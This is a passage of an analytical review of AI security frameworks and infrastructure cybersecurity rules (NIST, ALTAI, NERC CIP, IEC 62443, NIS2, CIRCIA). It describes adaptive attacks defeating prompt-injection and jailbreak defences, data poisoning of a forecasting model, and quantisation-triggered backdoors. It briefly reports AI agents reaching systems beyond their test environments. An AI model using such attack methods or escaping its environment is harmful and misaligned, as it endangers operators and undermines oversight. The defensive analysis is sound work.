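As a result, the gap can rise when a framework improves. If NIST fixed all 29 concerns rated medium or low but none of the 49 serious ones, its framework's gap would rise to 100%. Adding dozens of vague but fairly harmless provisions would lower the gap.

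The published percentages also disagree with the paper's own counts:

| Rating | NIST | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| High | 30 | 17 | 16 |
| Medium | 26 | 10 | 11 |
| Low | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| High or extremely high, from these counts | 62.8% | 60.7% | 63.3% |
| Published gap | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |

One table in the paper swaps the NIST and ALTAI counts, listing 28 concerns for NIST and 78 for ALTAI. The text, the counts by root cause and the final results all give 78 for NIST and 28 for ALTAI. The percentages support this, since 54 out of 78 is 69.23% and no whole number out of 28 gives that figure.

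The published gaps correspond to 54, 21 and 24 serious concerns, which is five, four and five more than the counts show. This is probably because the paper has two slightly different rules for a "high" rating. A risk matrix in its appendix rates a concern that is likely and of moderate severity as medium, while the definition of the gap counts the same combination as high. Fourteen concerns with that combination would account for the entire difference. Someone could confirm this from the audit's spreadsheet of individual ratings.

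If that is right, the ranking by gap depends on how the researchers classify one combination of ratings. Counting it as high puts the ICO toolkit almost 11 percentage points behind NIST's framework, while counting it as medium puts all three documents within three points of one another, with ALTAI slightly ahead.

Neither rule explains the 56.41% gap (44 of 78 concerns) that the paper's discussion section gives for NIST. The same section gives Root Cause Vulnerability Scores of 8.50 and 5.79 and an Attack Vector Potential Index of 4.23, although the paper's formulas cap both measures at 1. These figures may be left over from an earlier version of the calculations.

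Cyber Science Lab's web page on *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* describes the 69.23% figure as the share of identified risks that NIST fails to address.

### A root-cause score that depends on the number of causes

Each cause's Root Cause Vulnerability Score is its share of a framework's total risk, so the scores always add up to 1. Their average therefore depends only on the number of causes. It is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 for four causes and 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 for three, whatever the document contains. Madhavan and colleagues interpret ALTAI's average of 0.33, the highest of the three frameworks, as a sign that its weaknesses are concentrated in a few areas, but the average shows only that ALTAI was scored on three causes.

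The audit found concerns in all four categories for NIST's framework and the ICO toolkit, but in only three for ALTAI, because the experts rejected its one "unenforceable" concern. That rejection worsened ALTAI's score, even though it meant the experts found less wrong with it.

The scores for each cause would be more informative than their average, because they would show whether, say, poor data protection accounted for more of the risk than vague wording.

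### An attack index without attacks

The Attack Vector Potential Index is supposed to measure how exposed a framework leaves its users to attack. Its formula multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk. If concerns from different causes have similar average risk scores, those two shares are nearly equal, and the index becomes the sum of the squared shares of concerns:

NIST: (32/78)² + (20/78)² + (16/78)² + (10/78)² = 0.29

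ALTAI: (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.51

ICO toolkit: (11/30)² + (9/30)² + (8/30)² + (2/30)² = 0.30

These match the published values to two decimal places, so the researchers' risk ratings make almost no difference to the index. The index measures how far a few causes dominate the list of concerns, using the same sum economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause.

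A framework with one trivial flaw would get the worst possible score, 1. A framework with 1,000 dangerous flaws spread evenly over the four causes would get about 0.25, better than any of the three in the audit. A utility should not use this index to choose a framework.

### What remains of the audit

The audit's strongest finding is that many provisions leave something important undefined. Five experienced readers identified these gaps, and outside experts accepted most of the types of problem they described. Under-defined processes alone account for 60 of the 136 concerns. This matters to a regulator that wants to judge a utility by NIST's framework, because if the text doesn't define "acceptable limits", a water company can set the limit for its dosing model at whatever the model already achieves.

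Some of the vagueness is deliberate. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes NIST's framework as based on outcomes so that it stays useful as technology changes. The audit's researchers also assessed each document on its own, while a utility may get the missing detail from another standard. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has argued that because AI is software, general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some AI risks if organisations have guidance on applying them. These standards work better for access controls than for poisoned sensor data.

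Madhavan and colleagues accept that the frameworks may succeed at their original purposes, but they object to organisations treating the frameworks as security guides. That warning is reasonable and does not depend on the indices.

The frameworks can't be ranked by their number of concerns either, because longer documents contain more lines to criticise and NIST's framework came with a Playbook. Reading line by line is also a poor way to find omissions. A researcher can object to a vague sentence about data quality, but has no sentence to object to if the document never mentions prompt injection. The researchers acknowledge that they did not account for concerns they missed.

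Most of the audit's real-world examples have little to do with infrastructure. They include a biased recruiting tool at Amazon, a chatbot that users taught to be offensive, and tax websites that sent customers' data to Meta. The closest is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, which was an accident, not an attack. Every incident the audit uses to illustrate a weakness in NIST's framework happened before NIST published the framework in January 2023, so none can show what happens to an organisation that follows it.

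An earlier study by Stevens and colleagues, whose method the researchers adapted, also found vague rules among 148 issues in three US digital-security standards. Vague wording is evidently a common weakness of compliance documents, whether or not they cover AI.

### Studies that start from the threats

A better test of coverage would start with a list of attacks and check what each framework requires against them. *Closing the Chain* (2025) does this for ordinary software. It takes three supply-chain cases (SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils), identifies the techniques attackers used, and looks for protective tasks missing from ten security frameworks. Two of its authors then rechecked the frameworks to see whether each gap was real. This method can find missing rules that the line-by-line audit could easily overlook.

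An obvious starting list for AI is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes ATLAS as covering attackers' behaviour systematically and NIST's framework as centred on governance and lifecycle guidance. Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* proposes using ATLAS for infrastructure, along with a large database of AI risks. The study reviews research on deepfakes, poisoning and supply chains, but it doesn't score any compliance framework against the attacks.

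The largest comparison so far, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to systems of several AI agents. A guide to agent security from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, came first with 65.3% coverage.

That percentage probably overstates coverage. It seems to be the guide's average score divided by the maximum of 3, and the lowest possible score seems to be 1, so a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. On a scale from 0% for no coverage to 100% for full coverage, OWASP's guide would get about 48%. This would also explain how the paper can report 65.3% overall and still conclude that no framework covers most of any category of threat.

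The list of threats is a weaker point. Nguyen and colleagues had an AI model generate about 1,700 candidates, and one certified professional did the initial review. They also prompted the model to explain how each threat differed from those already covered in NIST's publications. That put NIST's framework at a disadvantage, because the researchers had tried to exclude threats it handles. Many of the threats also concern who pays for an agent's computing time, which would be a low priority in a control room.

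*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats into nine groups and links them to parts of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor could use the links to find the provisions on poisoning, but couldn't tell from them whether following those provisions would stop an attacker.

Huwyler also classified 133 publicly reported AI incidents from May to November 2025. Misuse, which includes deepfakes and prompt injection, accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain problems for seven. The other six groups, which include poisoning and evasion, accounted for only nine, perhaps partly because such attacks are hard to notice. With so few public reports, anyone testing frameworks against these attacks has to rely mainly on laboratory research.

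Other comparisons look at failures that need no attacker. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) checked five frameworks, including NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, against common management problems in public bodies. None had controls for "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. That gap could easily matter at a water utility, since almost half of respondents to AWWA's survey had no policy on AI use. An engineer who pastes plant data into an unapproved chatbot bypasses any protections the utility has put on its approved one.

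Many organisations use tables that match the provisions of one framework with those of another, so that they can do the compliance work once. Dhiman calls such tables incomplete and sometimes misleading, because the EU AI Act governs particular systems while ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages AI. A utility could match every line of the two documents and still have a gas-pressure controller that fails the Act's security requirement.

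None of these studies compared organisations that follow a framework with similar ones that don't, or attacked a system before and after its operator applied one. Only tests like these could establish what a figure like the 69.23% appears to show. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still lists measurable security standards among the things AI lacks. It recommends that such standards specify which components need protection, against which threats, and how much protection is enough.

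## Why resistance to attack is hard to certify

Suppose a standard did set a level of protection, such as allowing no more than one in a thousand attacks on a water plant's dosing model to succeed. Someone would still have to show that a particular model meets it. Auditors are good at collecting process evidence, which shows that staff followed a procedure, such as logging every change to the training data. But the standard would need security evidence, which shows that the model keeps giving acceptable doses while someone competent tries to make it fail.

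*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) sums up ISO certification in the question "Did you follow the right procedures?" and calls conformity assessment under the EU AI Act "document-based and episodic". Saparning is promoting a rival scheme, but the description is fair.

Auditors have practical reasons to prefer process evidence. They can check a change log in an afternoon, and a second auditor would probably reach the same conclusion. An attack test requires specialists, a copy of the model and a decision about what the attacker knows, and its result depends on the specialists' skill. There is also no standard test. NIST (2025), in the previous edition of its vocabulary of attacks, says that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes research results "routinely incomparable".

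### 3,000 tests without a failure

The simplest security evidence is a long run of successful tests. Suppose a tester feeds the dosing model 3,000 sets of readings, picked at random from the plant's records, and every dose is acceptable. If the model fails on a share p of such inputs, its chance of passing all 3,000 tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that fails more often than this would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests.)

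This only works if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and ordinary operation can break that condition. When Hoque and colleagues mixed their training and test data at random, their detector of grid attacks had an average F1 score of 0.96. When they trained it on the first three-quarters of each recording and tested it on the rest, the score was 0.80, although each recording lasted only minutes. The scores of four other kinds of model fell by 0.05 to 0.12 in a similar comparison. Even the lower scores may overstate performance, because each type of attack had its own recording and the models may have learned to recognise the recordings rather than the attacks.

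An attacker breaks the condition on purpose, by looking for the rare inputs that the random tests missed.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 random tests find no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% |

A failure rate measured on random inputs is very little help in predicting how long an attacker would need to find a harmful input. If a model sets a dose every five minutes and fails once in a million times, it gives a bad dose about once every nine and a half years on average. But an attacker who can choose the inputs doesn't have to wait. In Chao and colleagues' attack on demand forecasts, the attacker could alter 288 weather values. Just choosing whether to raise or lower each value by a fixed amount gives 2²⁸⁸ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶. If one in a million of these were harmful, the attacker would have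 about 5 × 10⁸⁰ to find. The attacker also doesn't have to guess at random, because they can use the model's outputs to see which changes are helping.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Testing with real attacks has a similar weakness if the attacks are a fixed, known set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attackers who studied each defence and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

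The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, who got past the defences in every scenario. However, the researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort a real attacker would need to defeat each defence. They also tested each defence on its own, while a careful utility would use several.

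Most other studies show a similar pattern, with lower attack success rates. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attackers beat all eight defences more than half the time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that looked strongest on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, though the model they protected was small. Sensor models have the same problem. Hoque and colleagues' adaptive attack on their own grid detector cut its average F1 score from 0.97 to 0.33.

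Developers often still skip this kind of test. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that some prompt will always get past a language model's guardrails. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Guardrails are also a finite set of rules. The proof does not show how to find the prompt or how long finding it would take. It covers only prompts, so it does not directly apply to a model that reads only turbidity and temperature.

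### A guarantee against every small change

The best counterexample to all this pessimism is randomised smoothing, the defence that adds random noise to an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee covers every attack below a certain size, including attacks that nobody has invented. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large that size is. The method goes as follows:

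1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s.
2. Run the model on every copy and use the most common answer.
3. Estimate pA, the probability of the most common answer, and pB, the probability of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the certified radius:

R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

F is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into standard deviations. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, F(pA) is 1.28 and F(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change to the input shorter than 0.64 can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. Grid software measures the residual the same way.

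The guarantee holds because changing the input slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud still overlaps most of the old one. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst that any model could do with the remainder. If there are only two possible answers, the example gives:

| Length of the attacker's change | Lowest possible share of copies that keep the original answer |
|---|---|
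| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

Below 0.64, the original answer always remains the majority answer. Random sampling is reliable here, unlike in the 3,000 tests, because the defender draws the noise and the attacker cannot influence it. The method also works with any model, however large.

The guarantee can also understate how well a system resists attack. In experiments on network intrusion detection, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that the rate at which a smoothed detector resisted fixed attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than its certified rate, although the two rates are calculated slightly differently.

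The added noise lowers accuracy, though. Cohen and colleagues' image classifier gave a correct answer with a radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of test images. For a radius of 3, that share fell to 12%, and the noise needed for that radius cut accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. These results are from 2019, but noise still causes errors, as the false alarms from Hoque and colleagues' smoothed detector showed.

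### Why the radius rarely fits a physical attack

Suppose that engineers rescale every reading so that one unit is the sensor's normal standard deviation, and that this is half a metre for the level in a water tank. A certified radius of 0.64 then covers an error of up to 32 centimetres in the reported level, provided the attacker changes nothing else. In the earlier poisoning example, the attacker wanted to report 4.00 metres while the tank was nearly empty, an error of about eight units, or more than twelve times the radius.

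More noise would increase the radius, but certifying eight units with the same probabilities would require an s of about 6.2 units, or 3.1 metres. The tank normally fills to 3.00 metres, so that much noise would obscure the reading.

The guarantee assumes that attackers keep their changes small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1 covers an attacker who alters 1,000 pixels by only 8 brightness levels out of 255. The assumption makes some sense for a photograph, where a person might notice a large change, but a sticker on a road sign is a large change too. A false sensor reading only has to be plausible. Liu and colleagues' false grid readings pass the usual check however large they are, as long as they agree with one another.

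An attacker may measure the size of a change differently than the certificate does. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show how much protection can be lost when converting between the two measures. If an attacker may change all 288 weather values a little, a certified radius of 0.64 covers only 0.64/√288, or about 0.04 units per value.

A measure based on the physics of the plant would suit operators better, but researchers have hardly begun to develop one. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which reviews work on sensor-data detectors, calls certification "thin". The only guarantee it reports depends on how well two series of readings line up in time, not on a physical law.

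A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the false report of 4.00 metres has already reached the model, the model may answer "tank full" and receive a certificate with a large radius for that answer. Smoothing cannot detect a backdoor either, because it makes no assumptions about how the model behaves. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to rule out places to search.

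Some worry that certified robustness will become "security theater", and note that smaller organisations may be able to satisfy an auditor just by recording the certificates. The mathematical guarantee would then serve only as further evidence that a process was followed. They acknowledge the counterargument that a partial guarantee is better than none. That seems right when an attacker can make only small changes to the model's input, but it gives little reassurance to an operator whose attacker controls the sensor.

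### How certificates go out of date

Even a good test result applies only to one version of a model, one kind of data and the attacks known at the time. Retraining produces a different model. In the tank example, five rounds of retraining were enough to make the detector accept the false level, so a test passed before the first round would no longer have been valid after the fifth. An operator that retrains monthly would need twelve new attack tests a year to keep its evidence current, whereas process evidence is much easier to renew.

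Vendor updates can change a model in ways that look harmless. To run a model on a small device, vendors often quantise it, which means storing its numbers less precisely. NIST warns in its 2025 edition that an attacker can prepare a language model that seems benign at full precision but becomes harmful once someone quantises it with a common method. A laboratory that tested only the full-precision model would not have tested the version that runs on the device.

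A certificate can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Conditions at the plant drift from those in the test, as they did within minutes in Hoque and colleagues' recordings. Researchers also find new attacks. In March 2025 NIST described research on agent security as still in its early stages, and 20 months later it published a draft that focuses on attacks against agents. An agent that passed every test available in early 2025 might never have been tested against the attacks that now matter most.

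Saparning proposes certificates that expire and that the issuer can suspend after a serious incident or when the model drifts. This would be an improvement, but the issuer would have to notice the problem first, and poisoning can look just like routine retraining.

### Faults that don't choose their moment

Certification works much better for a pressure switch. Suppose wear, dirt or a loose contact makes the switch fail once in every 1,000 times it is needed. These faults occur more or less at random, so tests on a sample give a good estimate of how often the rest will fail. If a plant installs a second such switch that fails independently, the chance that both fail at once is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

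None of this arithmetic applies to deliberate attacks. An attacker who can disable one switch may be able to disable the other in the same way, and would do it when both are needed. Grid equipment is already certified against corrupted data and electromagnetic interference, but Hoque and colleagues note that existing standards do not cover deliberate manipulation.

Design flaws are not random either. Every switch from a faulty batch may stick at the same temperature, and every copy of a program contains the same bug. Safety engineers can't rely on failure rates alone for software, so they also use a good deal of process evidence, such as design reviews and test records. But a bug causes accidental damage only if the conditions that trigger it happen to occur, and an attacker can create those conditions deliberately.

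Engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. According to NIST's 2025 edition, the high cost of such proofs largely confines them to uses where regulations require them, in fields such as avionics and cryptography. It describes the method as promising for neural networks but still too expensive for today's large models.

### What is still worth certifying

Process controls remove common errors that attackers depend on, though they may prove little about resistance to attack. In July 2026, exposed credentials and an account with far too much access helped OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models reached real companies because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. Routine checks could have caught all of these mistakes. No one knows how many incidents such checks prevent, so the case for them rests on examples like these.

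Attack tests are useful as long as nobody reads too much into a pass. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, and the developer can then fix it. NIST's 2025 edition argues that testing before release can close off many routes and make an attack more expensive than most attackers will accept. Vassilev draws the same lesson from the proof and, in NIST's June 2026 announcement of it, recommends constant attack testing, regular updates and preparation for a quick recovery to make new exploits too expensive to find. This may well be achievable against criminals, who have easier targets, but it is less reassuring for a national grid that a foreign government wants to switch off.

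The most promising response is to certify the limits around the model instead of the model itself. NIST's 2025 edition suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to an attacker will produce malicious output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that this works. It tested nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was a filter, written in ordinary code, that checked the model's responses before the user saw them and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

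Those 15,000 attacks do not justify claiming a failure rate of 3/15,000, or 0.02%, because they were not a random sample. A better reason to trust the filter is that an inspector can read its code and work out what it will block. The filter's task was probably easy, though, because the people who wrote it knew which secrets to look for.

Some limits in a plant are just as simple. If a controller accepts pump speeds only in whole percentages and caps them at 90%, a tester can try all 101 possible commands. The result stays valid even if the model is retrained, replaced or taken over by an attacker, provided none of these events can change the cap. But a fixed cap is crude, and at night 90% may still be fast enough to burst a pipe. A limit that took account of the pressure would be more precise, but it would depend on a sensor. Xia's voltage check for solar plants was a limit of this kind,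 and well-designed false data got some unsafe requests past it. To certify such a limit, an inspector would have to examine its sensors as closely as its code.

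## Infrastructure cybersecurity rules and the AI systems they miss

The EU AI Act leaves most demand forecasting to the security rules for infrastructure. Many of those rules are stricter than the voluntary AI frameworks, and some carry large fines. But they mainly protect computers, accounts and networks. An attacker may be able to corrupt what a model learns without breaking into any of these.

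Suppose a regional grid operator buys demand forecasts from a vendor. The vendor trains a model on the operator's past demand and on archived data from a weather company, runs it on rented cloud servers, and sends new forecasts to the control room every hour. Staff use the forecasts to decide how many power stations to have ready. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes similar uses of machine learning for forecasts and real-time advice. The cloud arrangement in this example is invented.

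An attacker who wants the forecasts to be too low on cold evenings could:

- steal a vendor employee's login and replace the model;
- alter the weather company's archive, so that the model learns the wrong link between cold and demand;
- falsify the weather data that the model receives on the day.

### NERC CIP and the 15-minute test

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the bulk electric system, which is roughly the high-voltage grid. The standards become mandatory in the US once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and fines for violations can exceed $1 million a day.

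An operator first identifies which of its computer systems the standards cover. A system is covered if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid relies on. The 15 minutes start when the system goes wrong or fails to work when needed, and having a backup does not exempt it. The operator then ranks each covered system as high, medium or low impact, mostly by the facility it serves.

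Suppose that at noon the poisoned model forecasts demand of 20,000 megawatts for 6 p.m. Staff arrange 20,500 megawatts to be safe, but demand reaches 20,800 and the grid is 300 megawatts short. Whether the CIP standards cover a system depends on how quickly it can affect the grid. The bad forecast took six hours to cause a shortage, so the model almost certainly falls outside the standards, even if the shortage causes blackouts. Software that adjusts generators every few minutes could be covered even if it could do less damage.

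The test makes sense for equipment that can fail before anyone has time to react. With six hours, staff could notice that demand is exceeding the forecast and start another power station. But some stations take many hours to start, and staff would first have to stop trusting the forecast.

If the standards did cover the model at medium or high impact, the operator would have to control access to it, check for security patches at least every 35 days and track software changes. These measures would make the stolen login harder to use, and replacing the model file might count as a software change. None of them involves checking whether the weather archive is accurate or how the model responds to false inputs. Energy Central, a website for the power industry, points out that almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it.

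Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* reports that operators cannot in practice put medium- or high-impact systems in the cloud, although no CIP requirement forbids it. The standards assume that an operator can identify the hardware it has to protect, but a cloud provider may move a customer's work between many machines. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of standards that operators could choose instead of the existing ones for any given asset. Unless the new series also changes the 15-minute test, it still would not cover the forecast.

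Some CIP protections still apply to information in the cloud. According to Mejia in *Grid Transformation*, two standards would still apply if the operator gave the vendor protected details of its grid systems. These standards mainly govern who can see the information. Past demand figures probably don't qualify as protected details, and limiting who can read a record does little to show that it is accurate.

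In a January 2026 roadmap quoted by the American Public Power Association, NERC describes the growing share of operational technology outside its medium- and high-impact standards as a security risk. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* highlights low-impact systems, including those at some solar, wind and battery sites. FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for low-impact systems in March.

Attacks on AI are a lower priority. A survey that fed into the roadmap's risk assessment ranked supply-chain risk first, cloud compromise eighth and the targeting of AI tools 18th, according to a presentation by Texas RE (2026), which monitors compliance with the standards in Texas. The ranking reflects respondents' opinions, and its categories overlap, since tampering with a model before a vendor delivers it would also be a supply-chain attack.

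### IEC 62443 and its security levels

IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for industrial control systems. It is not a law, but operators can require it in contracts. An operator divides its systems into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. It assesses the risks to each and sets a target security level, based on the kind of attacker that the zone or conduit should withstand:

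| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A sophisticated attacker with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | A sophisticated, highly motivated attacker with extensive resources and the same knowledge |

The level determines how strict the requirements are for areas like user authentication, data integrity and restricted data flow. This is more precise than NIST's AI framework, which does not specify an attacker.

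In the example, the forecasting service would have its own zone, with a conduit to the control room. The operator could require the vendor to authenticate its connection, and could check each forecast before using it. That check would catch a forecast of minus 5 megawatts, but it would miss a forecast of 20,000 when the true figure will be 20,800, because 20,000 is a plausible value. A level 4 conduit would deliver the poisoned forecast unchanged. The operator could include poisoning in its risk assessment for the zone, but the security levels don't measure how well a model resists poisoning.

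### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers organisations rather than particular machines. It applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, transport and cloud computing, and to all the network and information systems they use to operate or provide services. A grid operator therefore can't exclude the forecasting service on the grounds that its errors take six hours to do harm. The cloud provider also has its own security duties.

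Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures that take account of all hazards. The minimum list includes supply-chain security, secure purchasing and maintenance, access control and business continuity. An operator could reasonably conclude that it must ask the vendor how the vendor checks weather data and have a second forecast in case the first fails. Another might decide that the vendor's information security certificate is enough. The list does not mention data poisoning, so what operators must do about it depends largely on national regulators.

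The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products with digital parts that connect to a device or network. As adopted in 2024, it applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk duties for infrastructure start to apply. The same AI model could fall inside or outside the Cyber Resilience Act, depending on how the vendor sells it. A forecasting service that staff open in a browser would mostly fall outside. But if the vendor sold control-room software that could not do its job without the vendor's cloud model, the cloud processing would count as part of the product.

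Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, protect data and programs against unauthorised changes, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. These duties would help against the stolen login but are less suited to the poisoned archive, because there the vendor's own authorised retraining changes the model.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering a model's behaviour under attack, because it links to Article 15, the AI Act's security requirement. For a high-risk AI system to rely on this link, its declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection Article 15 requires. Under a recital, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. But the link covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission does not count demand forecasts as high-risk.

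For the cloud-hosted forecast, the four sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Covers the forecast? | Servers and accounts | Training data | Behaviour under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Almost certainly not | No duty for this model | No | No |
| IEC 62443 | If the operator or a contract applies it | Yes | Against unauthorised changes | No specific test |
| NIS2 | Yes | Yes | Possibly, through supplier checks | No specific test |
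| Cyber Resilience Act | Only as part of a product | Yes, if covered | Against unauthorised changes, if covered | Explicitly only for high-risk AI |

The servers may still have some protection even without a duty under CIP. Auditors regularly check large cloud providers against ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme, although Energy Central notes that these miss some cloud-specific risks.

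### Reporting a poisoned model that stays online

Even where no rule would have prevented an attack, a report from one operator could warn others that use the same vendor. The US passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 partly to enable such warnings. It will require covered organisations to report qualifying incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when a final rule takes effect, according to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*.

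That has not happened yet. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finalize it, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The government's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, still showed it as pending in a version with entries up to 4 December. The draft is not public, and the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says it is unclear how much CISA has changed. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, try to infer the changes from public meetings that CISA held in June.

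Under the 2024 proposal, CISA would require a report if an incident led to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems or network;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes;
- a disruption of its ability to operate or to deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or service provider, or the supply chain.

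The stolen login would probably be reportable if the attacker used it to reach the grid operator's systems or confidential records. CISA (2024) lists unauthorised access with credentials taken from a managed service provider among the likely reportable incidents in its summary.

The poisoned archive is much harder to classify. CISA treats the unauthorised modification of information on a system as a loss of integrity, which would include altering training records on the operator's own computers. Whether the loss was "substantial" would depend on factors such as its type, volume, impact and duration. Volume would be a poor guide, because a few altered records can do a lot of damage. In the example, though, the attacker altered records at the weather company. Nobody entered the grid operator's systems, which stayed online, and the model worked as trained.

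The best argument for reporting the incident is probably its effect on resilience. CISA uses a NIST definition of resilience that includes the ability to prepare for changing conditions, which is what a demand forecast is for. CISA also declined to limit reporting to operational technology, to systems the organisation considers critical, or to particular methods of attack. A rule written this way could cover attacks on AI that nobody had thought of in 2024.

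But the proposal covers only harm that has already happened, not imminent risk, so if the operator found the poisoned records in July, before the first cold evening, it might have nothing to report. NIS2 is stricter because it also covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption, so the same discovery could be reportable in Germany but not in Texas. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally, a final report within a month of that notification.

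The operator also has to suspect an attack. CISA would require a report even when the cause was unconfirmed, as long as the operator reasonably believed that someone might have acted without authority. But poisoning can look very much like ordinary model drift, and an engineer who blames the bad forecasts on an unusual winter wouldn't suspect an attack.

In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form for incident reports, which remain voluntary for most organisations. Mascellino explains that organisations use it to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and to describe the attackers' behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a general catalogue of techniques. A poisoned weather archive doesn't fit neatly into any of those four categories. Two operators with the same problem could describe it so differently that CISA might not connect their reports.

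Grid operators already have a separate duty under the CIP standards to report some incidents, within an hour in serious cases. That duty applies only to systems the standards cover, so it would not apply to the forecast.

### Australia's duty to manage hazards

Australian law gives operators a broader duty. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires many of them to have a risk management programme. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin in 2024, these operators must identify hazards that pose a "material risk" to their infrastructure, then minimise or eliminate those risks as far as reasonably practicable. The programme must address four kinds of hazard: cyber and information security, personnel, supply chains, and physical and natural hazards. The accompanying rules count deliberate or accidental manipulation of a critical component as a material risk.

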